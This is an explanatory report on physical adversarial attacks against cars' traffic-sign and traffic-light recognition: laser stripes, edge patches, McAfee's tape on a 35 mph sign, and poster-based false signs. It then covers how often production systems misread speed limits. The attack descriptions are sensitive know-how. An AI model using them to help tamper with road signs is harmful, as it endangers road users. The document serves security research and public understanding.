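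Laser attacks on traffic light recognition usually target the camera rather than the signal. Many cameras read their sensor row by row, so a rapidly flashing laser affects only some rows and leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. If the stripe crosses the image of the traffic light, the software may report the wrong colour. Researchers have used this method to make software mistake red for green and, much more easily, green for red. The attacker has to keep the beam on a moving car's camera and get the stripe to fall in the right place.

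### A patch around the edge

Ji and colleagues changed only a narrow ring along the sign's edge, leaving the number or symbol untouched, whereas the stickers in the early experiments sat in the middle of the sign, where drivers look. The ring covered on average less than a tenth of the picture. A second neural network, which generated the ring's pattern, was trained to make the classifier err while keeping the colours and textures close to those of the surrounding sign. The program also averaged over small random rotations and changes in size, brightness and contrast, as in the turtle experiment.

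The researchers attacked four classifiers that labelled 97 to 99 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The patches made them misread 80 to 92 per cent of 265 digital pictures of signs, depending on the classifier. These are the best results from 100 rounds of training, and the early rounds did much worse. The team judged whether people would notice the patches by using formulas that measure how similar two images are. By most of these formulas, the patches were less conspicuous than the shadow attack, but the formulas cannot establish what a driver would notice.

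For the physical test, the team chose patches that had been designed on a version of GTSRB-CNN and had transferred best to other classifiers. It printed signs with these patches on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, straight on and 15 degrees to either side. The patches fooled that version of GTSRB-CNN in 78.3 per cent of photographs and the three other classifiers in 43.3 to 51.7 per cent. All four had correctly read prints of the same signs without patches.

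A sign that fills the width of an A4 sheet is 21 cm wide. From 1.5 m, it looks as large as a 75 cm road sign 5.4 m away, which is less than half the distance a car needs for moderate braking from 30 km/h. The success rate was already falling as the phone moved back from 0.5 to 1.5 m, so the results may not hold at the distances at which a car has to read a sign. The researchers also cropped each photograph before classifying it, so the Illinois group's 2017 objection remains unanswered for this attack.

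## Do these attacks work on cars that people can buy?

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published a test in which a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made a Tesla accelerate towards 85 mph. The tape was about 2 inches (5 cm) long and extended the middle stroke of the 3. McAfee tested a Model S and a Model X from 2016, which both read signs with an EyeQ3, a camera system from Mobileye, which supplies many carmakers.

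### From four stickers to a strip of tape

The team first tested stickers on its own sign classifier, which was connected to a webcam. Stickers in random places did not fool it, but stickers in calculated positions made it read a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. Similar stickers then fooled the Teslas almost immediately, although the team had no access to Mobileye's software. The cars displayed 85 mph rather than the 45 mph that the classifier had read.

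The researchers then removed the stickers one by one to find out when the attack would fail. The display still showed 85 when only the piece of tape was left. They could therefore fool this camera without any calculation, using a mark that made a 3 look more like an 8.

A wrong number on the display could speed up these Teslas only if a function called Speed Assist passed it to the cruise control as the target speed. This seemed to happen only when the driver switched on the cruise control by tapping its lever twice. McAfee says the driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) nevertheless reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which is actually the difference between the two limits. In *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (2020), Stumpf points out that the video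 ends at 50 mph, and that the cruise control also responds to the car in front, so the tape could not have made the Tesla drive into traffic.

McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye of its findings in autumn 2019. Both thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix existing cars. Mobileye said that its newer cameras handled such signs, and a 2020 car with the latest version did read the taped sign correctly, in what McAfee called very limited testing. Mobileye also argued that the tape could fool a human driver, and that it had designed the system to assist drivers, not to drive autonomously, according to *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020).

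McAfee responds to the first argument by saying that many people who saw the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. That doesn't show they read it correctly, because a person who misread the sign as 85 would not have noticed the tape either. A proper test would have been to ask drivers what the limit was. Most would probably have doubted an 85 mph limit on an ordinary street, whatever the digits looked like.

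Tesla used the EyeQ3 from September 2014 to October 2016, and Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 vulnerable Teslas were on the road. Audi, Mazda and Nissan also used the chip, but nobody appears to have tested their cars with the tape. A misread sign might not have changed their speed, because that depends on how each carmaker connects the camera to the cruise control.

### Thirty attacks on four models

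The McAfee test involved one camera system. Wang and colleagues, who had checked how common sign recognition is in American cars, tried published attacks on four production models, which they identified only as C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C2 recognised both stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 recognised only speed limits, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers used real stop signs and 25 mph signs.

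Wang and colleagues reproduced three hiding attacks: RP2, the sticker attack by Zhao and colleagues, and one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022). They designed each attack on two surrogates, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which are public models that stand in for the carmaker's secret one. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions make 30 combinations, and the team made three drives for each.

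An attack counted as successful only if it defeated the whole system. For a stop sign, this meant the car passed the sign without ever displaying it. For a speed limit sign, it meant the car didn't display the limit as it passed the sign, which is when these cars normally show a new limit.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Functions defeated, designed on YOLO v5 | Functions defeated, designed on Faster R-CNN |
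|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The attack with the best published results failed in every test, although Jia and colleagues had reported fooling a production car with it. The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

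Both successful attacks were against C2's stop sign function, and each worked in all three runs. That car is therefore easier to fool in this way than many research models, even though it comes from a leading brand. C2's speed limit function resisted all six attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the accuracy separately for each type of sign. They reported the weakness to the company.

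An attacker could not have predicted these results. RP2 defeated C2 when the team designed it on Faster R-CNN but not when they designed it on YOLO v5, while Zhao's attack succeeded only when designed on YOLO v5. To hide a stop sign from a particular car model, an attacker would have to buy or rent one and try several designs, but a design that worked could then work on every car with the same software.

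With only three runs per combination, each "100 per cent" or "0 per cent" is a rough figure. An attack that works 37 per cent of the time would still succeed in all three runs in 5 per cent of such tests, and one that works 63 per cent of the time would fail in all three equally often. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to production cars.

The comparison with 51.6 per cent is also inexact, because earlier papers generally counted the share of video frames in which an attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives.

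Research models are still vulnerable to these attacks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four ordinary classifiers on photographs of a real 35 mph sign with two printed RP2 bars attached, taken from four distances. The classifiers were right in only 6 of 16 cases. The furthest photograph was taken from 4.6 m, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a moving car.

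### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars keep a detected sign in memory. They parked each car, held up a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time, even after a minute. C2 continued to display a stop sign until the car had passed the spot. With a speed limit sign, the new limit appeared on the display as the car went by, although the sign was no longer there. These cars discarded a sign only after passing its location, a behavior called spatial memorization, whereas ordinary tracking software typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most. C1 did not have spatial memorization.

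Storing detected signs in memory makes hiding attacks harder, because an attacker has to keep the sign hidden during the whole approach. If the car detects the sign even briefly, perhaps for a second or less, it stores the sign. The same design makes appearing attacks easier, because a false sign detected only for a moment stays in memory until the car has passed it.

Wang and colleagues call memorization a potential major factor in the low success rate, but it can't be the whole explanation. In their tests, all six attacks on C1 failed even though it doesn't memorize signs, and the only car that any attack defeated, C2, does memorize them. The attacks that worked on C2 must have hidden the stop sign almost continuously, and those that failed on C1 probably had little effect on its detector. For the speed limit functions, we can't tell whether attacks failed because of memorization or because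 they had little effect on the detector, since the displays don't show what the detector found in each frame.

### From frames to drives

The researchers also turned the effect of memorization into a formula, so that others can estimate it without buying cars. Let *d* be the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, *v* its speed and *t* the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. The car then has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign on its way. If *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the attack's success rates at these chances, the overall rates are:

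Hiding attack: *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

Appearing attack: 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, so its overall success rate is the product of its rates at each chance. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so with the same rates it is always at least as successful overall. Published experiments usually report success over a few wide stretches of road, such as 10 to 15 m from the sign. In that case, the formula uses the rate for each stretch once for every chance within it.

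Suppose a car has 20 chances, all independent and with the same success rate.

| Success at each chance | Hiding attack, overall | Appearing attack, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 0% | 18% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | Almost 100% |

If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each chance keeps the sign hidden on only about one drive in eight, because it has to work all 20 times (0.9 to the 20th power is 0.12). An appearing attack has to work only once, so one that works just 10 per cent of the time at each chance puts a false sign on the display on about seven drives in eight.

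Averages can be even more misleading when an attack works at some distances and not at others. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50 per cent, but it would never succeed as a hiding attack and would always succeed as an appearing attack.

An attack's success depends heavily on how many chances the car has to memorise a sign, and for real cars that number is uncertain. In the memory test, displaying a sign for one second was enough, but the team tried nothing shorter. If a car needs a full second, it has only 3.6 chances over 50 m at 50 km/h. The 90 per cent hiding attack would then succeed on 68 per cent of drives, and the 10 per cent appearing attack on 32 per cent. To have 20 chances in that distance, the car would have to memorise a sign in 0.18 seconds, or about five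 frames.

The same calculation can be applied to the road tests by Zhao and colleagues, on a straight road at 30 km/h, where the hiding attack worked in 72 per cent of frames and the appearing attack in 76 per cent. With one chance in each of the three seconds of the approach, the hiding attack would succeed on 37 per cent of drives, because it has to work all three times. The appearing attack would succeed on 99 per cent, because it has to work at least once.

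Real frames are not independent, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same picture. A network that misses the sign in one will usually miss it in the next. Sunlight, dirt and the viewing angle also change little for much of the approach. In the extreme case, every chance would turn out like the first, and the overall rates would be 90 per cent for the hiding attack and 10 per cent for the appearing attack. The true rates should lie between these and the 12 and 88 per cent in the table. In the tests on the four cars, every combination succeeded either three times or not at all. Strongly linked frames could produce that pattern, as could attacks that work very well or very badly against a given car.

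### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars. UC Irvine, where the team worked, announced in a 2025 press release that such attacks could also make nonexistent signs "appear out of nowhere", and Wang said there that memorization makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. For production cars, this was a prediction based on the formula and the memory test, which used real signs.

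Earlier experiments fooled commercial systems with projected and displayed signs. In digital billboard tests by Nassi and colleagues, a stop sign shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled a Tesla, according to Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020). An eighth of a second was enough to fool a Mobileye device. At 30 frames a second, these times are about 13 and 4 frames. Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes another demonstration, in which a drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building and a Mobileye 630 Pro in a Renault Captur reported a limit of 90 km/h instead of 30. That device only informs the driver, so the car did not speed up. People could recognise these images as signs if they noticed them.

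A newer attack is designed to make a car detect a sign in a picture that people do not take for one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or advertising, some of them with pandas. Their program, DiffSign, repeatedly adjusts the image until YOLO v5 detects the chosen sign in it. It also penalises images that look too much like the real sign, because the generator otherwise tends to write "STOP" on them.

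The team printed the posters at 60 by 60 cm and tested them on two production cars from leading brands, which it did not name. One poster imitated a 5 km/h limit sign and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car drove past ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or at the side of the road, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, the team drove the car away to clear the sign from its memory. The false sign appeared on the display in 97 per cent of all runs.

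This rate is far higher than the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks, which fits the prediction that memorization makes appearing attacks easier. But the attack method, the cars and the signs were all different, so the gap may have other causes. DiffSign also transfers unusually well between detectors. Its stop sign poster, designed on YOLO v5, fooled six other detectors in 64 to 100 per cent of frames, so it might also have worked on cars that do not memorize signs. Ma and colleagues say they do not know why it transfers so well.

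The result also isn't an independent replication, since Wang and his co-author Alfred Chen took part in both studies. The paper mentions no tests with an ordinary poster of similar shape and colour. Such tests would show how much of the effect comes from the attack and how much from the cars' tendency to mistake round, sign-like pictures for signs. The Burger King and billboard cases suggest that cars make this mistake without any attack.

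The attack images only partly deceived people. Of 121 volunteers, 21 per cent said the attack images contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for pictures of real signs. But only 41 per cent thought these attack images were likely to appear in daily life. A driver might therefore find such a poster odd without realising what it is for.

On both cars, the researchers recorded only what the display showed. They used a driving simulator to test whether a false stop sign would make a car brake, and the simulated car stopped in all ten runs. Posters from two older methods never made it stop. The detector recognised at least one of them only at short range, too late to affect the car's driving. A real car might brake less readily than the simulated one, because it can check its map for a junction or wait for the driver to confirm.

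### What is still unknown

Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and perception software of autonomous vehicles and named limited real-world testing as one of the main gaps. Wang and colleagues estimate from the total sales of the brands involved that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate holds only if each brand uses much the same system in all its cars, but a brand may buy cameras from several suppliers or change its software between model years.

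Anonymity is normal when researchers report a security flaw, but it means that owners of C2 cannot find out that their car has the weakness, and other researchers cannot check whether the manufacturer has fixed it. The two cars that displayed false signs are also unnamed.

Researchers staged all the attacks described here, so the attacks show what is possible, not how often anyone tries it. According to Beene, Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research group, thought it "quite improbable" in 2020 that attackers would use the tape trick before cars became truly autonomous. That reasoning is weaker now that driverless taxis carry passengers every day. But removing a stop sign is still easier than designing a sticker that makes cars misread it.

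A real attack could also be hard to recognise. Police who found a strip of tape on a sign would probably take it for vandalism, and the driver might remember only that the car suddenly sped up.

Software changes can also make any of these results out of date. In 2020 McAfee noted that the newest Teslas did not appear to read traffic signs, but Tesla's current manual describes functions that depend on reading signs. An update can remove a weakness or introduce one, and none of the published tests followed the same car from one software version to the next.

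## How often do production cars misread or misapply signs on ordinary roads?

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars for insurers, published results on how accurately three production cars displayed speed limits. Its team had driven them about 4,500 miles (7,200 km) over more than three weeks, on many kinds of road and without tampering with any signs. The worst car displayed the correct limit over 91.3 per cent of the distance, but at only 74.3 per cent of the places where the limit changed.

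### Two scores for the same drive

The displays are part of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the speed limit function that the EU has required in new cars since July 2024. The table gives the scores from Auto Express's *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
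| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

A made-up example shows how the two scores can differ so much. Suppose a car drives 100 km and passes 20 speed limit changes. It gets five of them wrong, and each time it displays the wrong limit for 1.74 km, until another sign or the map corrects it. The display is wrong for 8.7 km in total, so the car scores 91.3 per cent by distance, but only 75 per cent by limit changes, because it got 15 of the 20 right.

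Accuracy looks higher when measured by distance because a car spends most of a drive far from any change of limit, when it only has to keep displaying the same number. The driver most needs the information where the limit changes. A display that still shows 60 mph where a village begins is wrong just when the driver should be slowing down.

Together, the scores also give a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong over 8.7 per cent of the distance and at 25.7 per cent of the changes. If every error began at a change, the average error lasted 8.7/25.7, or about a third, of the average distance between changes. The same calculation gives about a sixth for the BMW and an eighth for the Tesla. The Tesla made more errors than the BMW but seems to have corrected them at least as quickly.

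Yousif Al-Ani, a senior engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. The Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs. Many of these signs flicker faster than people can see, so a camera with a short exposure may catch them while they are dark.

All three cars sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. Al-Ani wants the software to filter out such numbers, according to Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*. A filter would prevent sudden acceleration or braking in cars whose cruise control follows the displayed limit, as in McAfee's tape test, but it would not supply the right limit. Some of the low numbers may have been correct readings of signs in car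 parks and other private sites in Britain, which often post 5 and 10 mph limits that a camera can see from the public road.

The published scores do not separate the possible causes of errors. When a car shows the wrong number at a change of limit, the camera may have missed the sign, misread it or picked up a sign for a side road, or the map may have been out of date. The Auto Express headline claim that the technology fails to read signs 25 per cent of the time therefore goes further than the data, and the figure applies only to the worst car. Slow recognition is not a major cause, because Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. Thatcham says the three systems represent 10 per cent of those in new cars, so others may do better or worse.

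### How a car passes the European test

The European Commission's approval rule requires these systems to have the correct speed limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance on a 400 km test drive, and for at least 80 per cent of the distance on each type of road (urban roads, country roads and motorways). Each type must make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15 per cent of the distance must be in darkness.

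A car can therefore be wrong over 20 of 100 km in towns and still pass, as long as it is wrong over no more than 20 km on the rest of the route. The MG would pass by about 5 km with its score from Thatcham's test. The authorities and the manufacturer agree on the route beforehand, and under the rule they should not choose an extreme one.

The drive has the same exclusions as the two-second rule, such as covered signs and fog. Under the rule, the system also doesn't have to handle limits that depend on the time of day, the weather or the vehicle's load. It may assume the most common condition, so if a street has a limit of 30 during school hours and 50 for the rest of the day, the test counts a car that always displays 50 as correct.

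A separate test checks whether the car can read signs that are not on its map, such as those at roadworks. Testers choose at least three different numerical signs, and the car must display the right limit for every one. This requirement is stricter than the road drive's, but each sign stands alone, undamaged and in plain view.

The manufacturer must also ensure that the system stays reliable for at least 14 years after the car is built. Map updates are free for only the first seven of those years. After that, the manufacturer may charge a reasonable fee, and an owner who doesn't pay will drive with an ageing map.

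Thatcham wants regulators to add a score for how well cars handle changes in the speed limit. Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90 per cent, which only the BMW would have reached. According to Autocar, Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, has been checking speed assistance on a 60-mile drive and a test track, and described the systems in the MG and in BMW's 5 Series as "adequate". It now plans drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

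### Recognised as 30, displayed as 50

Tesla's FSD clearly misapplied signs in Belgium in July 2026. Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested the system over three days and about 400 km, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). The group was interested in streets with low limits, many in Brussels. The results below come from its own summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), and from Landymore's *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (2026).

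| Type of street | Limit | Speed and driving | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h zone | 30 km/h | Over the limit on 55% of stretches, averaging 44 km/h on those | Wrong in 90% of zones |
| Residential zone | 20 km/h | Over the limit in 42% of cases | Sometimes too high |
| Cycle street | 30 km/h | Repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, which is illegal there | Wrong in all six streets |

In many of the 30 km/h zones, the screen showed that the car had recognised the sign, but then gave the driver a limit of 50 km/h. The group cites a World Health Organization figure that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

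The cause is not public. The car's map may list those streets as 50, or the software may cancel the lower limit too soon. In Belgium an ordinary speed limit sign applies only as far as the next junction, but a zone sign applies until another sign marks the end of the zone. A car that treated a zone sign like an ordinary one would go back to 50 after one side street. Tesla's records could show which explanation is right, but video of the screen can't.

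A cycle street requires more knowledge because its sign shows a bicycle and a car instead of a number, and the software has to connect that picture with several rules. In Belgian cycle zones, cyclists may use the full width of a one-way street, cars may not overtake them, and nobody may exceed 30 km/h (Belgian Police, *De regels van een fietszone*, 2025). Six streets is a small sample, but if the software has no rule for the sign, it will make the same mistake on every such street.

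The test is also limited because a campaign group chose the streets, looked for problems on them and judged the results, although its published videos show some of the errors. The group did not compare FSD with human drivers on the same streets, many of whom also exceed 30 km/h. It did report that FSD was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

### What Tesla and the regulators replied

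Tesla did not respond to Reuters, whose report Claims Journal carried. Earlier in September, Tesla had released a study concluding that cars using FSD drive at the speed of surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively.

Some of the speeding may be deliberate. In *Article 39*, a document arguing for European approval, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the detected limit when this suits the surrounding traffic. So the speeds in Brussels do not prove that the software misapplied a sign. The number on the display is better evidence, because deliberate speeding would not explain why the car showed 50 where the limit was 30.

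Tesla's supporting evidence includes 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which FSD exceeded the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. This evidence counters the charge that FSD drives recklessly fast, but it may miss misapplied signs. If "detected limit" means the limit the software settled on, the sample would exclude a car that drove at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone it mistook for a 50 km/h zone, because the car stayed under the limit it detected.

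The company also reports a pass rate above 99 per cent in more than 230,000 tests in six European cities, each covering a single road element such as a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing. It highlights results for roundabouts, junctions, crossings and giving way to cyclists. None of these depends much on knowing the speed limit, so a car could do very well in these tests and still display 50 in nearly every 30 zone.

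The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, and Belgium and several other countries followed. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW, as well as data from cars driven in Europe. RDW told Reuters that it would consider the Belgian report in its monitoring, but that it would have to evaluate all the information thoroughly before drawing any conclusion.

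Belgium relied partly on the Dutch data and shortened its own testing, Belga News Agency reported. The Belgian tests still covered 5,000 km. According to EVWire, officials designed them to include situations that differ from those on Dutch roads, such as bicycle streets and supplementary signs. The six failures in July suggest that approval did not depend on handling bicycle streets correctly.

A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry called FSD "a learning system" and said that the driver "remains 100% responsible". That is legally correct, but drivers can correct an error only if they notice it. Someone who missed the 30 sign and then looks at the screen will see a limit of 50, so the car's speed of 44 will seem cautious. Landymore reports that about a dozen European countries had provisionally approved FSD by mid-November.

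### A hundred days in Queensland

Researchers at the University of Queensland found similar trouble with signs whose meaning depends on the time of day. Zheng (2026) describes in *We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* how they used a Tesla Model Y with FSD every day for more than 100 days. They recorded more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important weakness in interpreting the road.

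In school zones and other places with time-restricted limits, the driver had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time. To get such a limit right, a car has to read the number and the smaller panel with the hours, then check the time and whether it is a school day. FSD once slowed down for a school zone in the evening, evidently because it recognised the number but ignored the hours.

Other events did not involve signs. The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. Zheng braked hard at a railway crossing where the car ahead had stopped, because he feared the Tesla would end up on the tracks. The team intervened on every trip. Zheng also writes that the system often drove with a precision few people could match, and that most errors occurred in everyday situations rather than rare ones.

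Five hundred events in 100 days is about five a day, but this is not an error rate. Zheng does not give the total distance or the number of events for each type of error, and some events needed no intervention. The 90 per cent figure is more informative because it refers to a particular situation, though it could come from a few school zones that the car passed every day. It also comes from one car, and the drivers knew they were looking for weaknesses.

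The article is an opinion piece and contains no reply from Tesla. Zheng's main proposal is to improve the roads with clearer markings and more frequent signs. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, which sponsors his professorship, would be responsible for much of that work.

Tesla's figures do not contradict his. The company says its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system. An attentive driver can prevent a collision by taking over when the system makes an error, so a car can have no collisions and still need the driver to intervene on every trip.

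### Waymo's school buses, closed lanes and police officers

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to catch such errors. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so their record is evidence of whether extra sensors prevent these errors.

In the United States, a school bus that stops to let children on or off flashes red lights and swings out a small stop sign from its side, and other drivers must stop and wait. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis drove past stopped school buses. Such a recall is usually a software update that doesn't require taking the cars to a workshop. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the taxis were still passing stopped school buses (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*).

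Waymo issued one recall after its taxis drove past signs closing a ramp and entered freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a recall notice that lists at least eight more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to keep its cars out of such lanes, but a few days later three more taxis entered lanes that road workers had closed with cones.

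California then barred Waymo from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The department listed three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass a police car during a traffic break, in which the police car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the vehicles behind it. Waymo also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country.

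On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that at some of these junctions, the taxis stopped for a police officer's hand signal but did not stay stopped. Rivers says the recalls cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, though The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed lanes, and described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

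These errors are rare compared with the distance the taxis cover. At the 3.90 million miles a week that Waymo averaged in the second quarter, its cars would have driven about 20.6 million miles between 1 October and 6 November. The eight known entries into closed freeway lanes work out to one for every 2.6 million miles. But Waymo's taxis drive mostly on ordinary streets, where this error can't happen, so the rate per mile of freeway must be much higher. Entries that nobody noticed are also missing from the count.

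Lidar should detect a row of traffic cones easily, day or night, because they are solid objects close to the car. It also accurately shows that the lane behind them is empty, so the lane looks safe to drive in unless the software recognises that the cones close it. This suggests that the fault lay in interpretation, but the public documents do not confirm it. California's regulator alleged that the cars both failed to recognise closed lanes and failed to avoid them, so a detection error is also possible.

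The officer's hand signal is a purer example. The car may see the green light correctly, but for the moment the light does not count. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says he had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one, but he saw a police car swerving ahead with its lights on and stayed behind it. He uses the example to argue that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that this was always going to be the hard part for driverless cars. Cars could pass this particular test without a general grasp of social life, since engineers could write a rule against overtaking a police car that is blocking the road, but the engineers have to think of each such case beforehand.

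### Red lights, stop signs and the question of cause

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether FSD breaks traffic laws, separate from its investigation of glare and fog. It covered about 2.9 million Teslas. The agency had 58 reports of alleged violations, which involved 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. The reports included cars driving through red lights, turning from the wrong lane and entering the wrong side of the road.

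In six of the reports, a Tesla with FSD engaged approached a red light, entered the junction and crashed. The cars could have crossed on red for several reasons. The detector may have missed the light, mistaken red for green or used the light for another lane. It may also have read the light correctly, but the part of the system that plans the car's path still sent the car through. Some owners complained that the car failed to stop, others that it stopped and then set off before the light changed, and others that the screen showed the wrong colour.

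A car that stops and then sets off on red has probably detected the light at least once, so a missed detection is unlikely to explain the whole event. A wrong colour on the screen is more direct evidence of a fault in the vision system. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla told the agency that it had fixed the problem there. Repeated errors at one junction suggest a cause specific to it, such as the position of the lights or a mistake in the map.

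Fatal crashes at stop signs also need careful interpretation. In 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed a young woman standing beside the car and badly injured her companion. The driver had bent down to look for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator. In 2025 a jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla.

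Tesla did not release its function for stopping at signs and lights until the following year, so even a correct reading of the sign would not have made the car stop. The crash therefore doesn't show that the car misread the sign. Nor does the jury's verdict, which concerned the company's responsibility for the crash. For a newer car that can stop at signs, investigators would need the recorded video, the detector's output and the planned path to tell whether the car missed a sign or misapplied it.

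### How often do people get it wrong?

People miss signs too, but there appears to be no reliable figure for how often drivers misread or overlook a speed limit on ordinary roads. The volunteers in the German benchmark labelled cropped pictures without having to watch the traffic or remember the limit a kilometre later.

Speeding statistics do not show how often human drivers get the limit wrong. According to Jervis in *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars*, the authorities in Britain caught more than 270,000 people in one year driving at over 40 mph in 30 mph zones. This is a count rather than a rate, and it depends on where the police put their cameras. It also combines drivers who knew the limit and ignored it with drivers who did not know it, and only the second group made an error comparable to a car displaying the wrong limit.

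Crash rates are easier to compare, but they don't measure how often cars misread signs. Tesla reports that cars using FSD in North America had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. A person supervises FSD, so this figure reflects the driver's corrections as well as the system's performance. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or route difficulty. If drivers switch FSD off when the road gets difficult, those miles count as manual driving.

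Norway's road authority called the company's statistics "self-produced" and found them hard to relate to official accident figures, newmobility.news reported. Even an independent crash rate would be a poor measure of how often cars misread signs, because most misread limits do not end in a collision.

A fair comparison would put drivers and cars on the same roads and score both at every change of limit. An observer could ask the driver for the current limit a few seconds after each sign and note what the car displays. People would probably do well where the limit fits the look of the road, since they can guess 30 in a village without seeing the sign. They might do worse than a camera on long, monotonous drives, when they can lose concentration. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can say whether the MG's 74.3 per cent is better or worse than an ordinary driver's score.

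## Why do vision networks fail where people do not?

Drivers still stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and they do not brake for the moon. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why neural networks get these cases wrong. The best-known experiments, from 2018 and 2019, mostly used pictures of everyday objects instead of road signs, so applying their results to signs involves some guesswork.

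### Shape or surface

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but fails when conditions change. Suppose every stop sign in a collection of photographs has a street-name plate above it. A network trained on them can lower its loss by detecting the plate. It will then make errors at junctions where the stop sign has no plate, but tests on similar photographs will not expose the problem.

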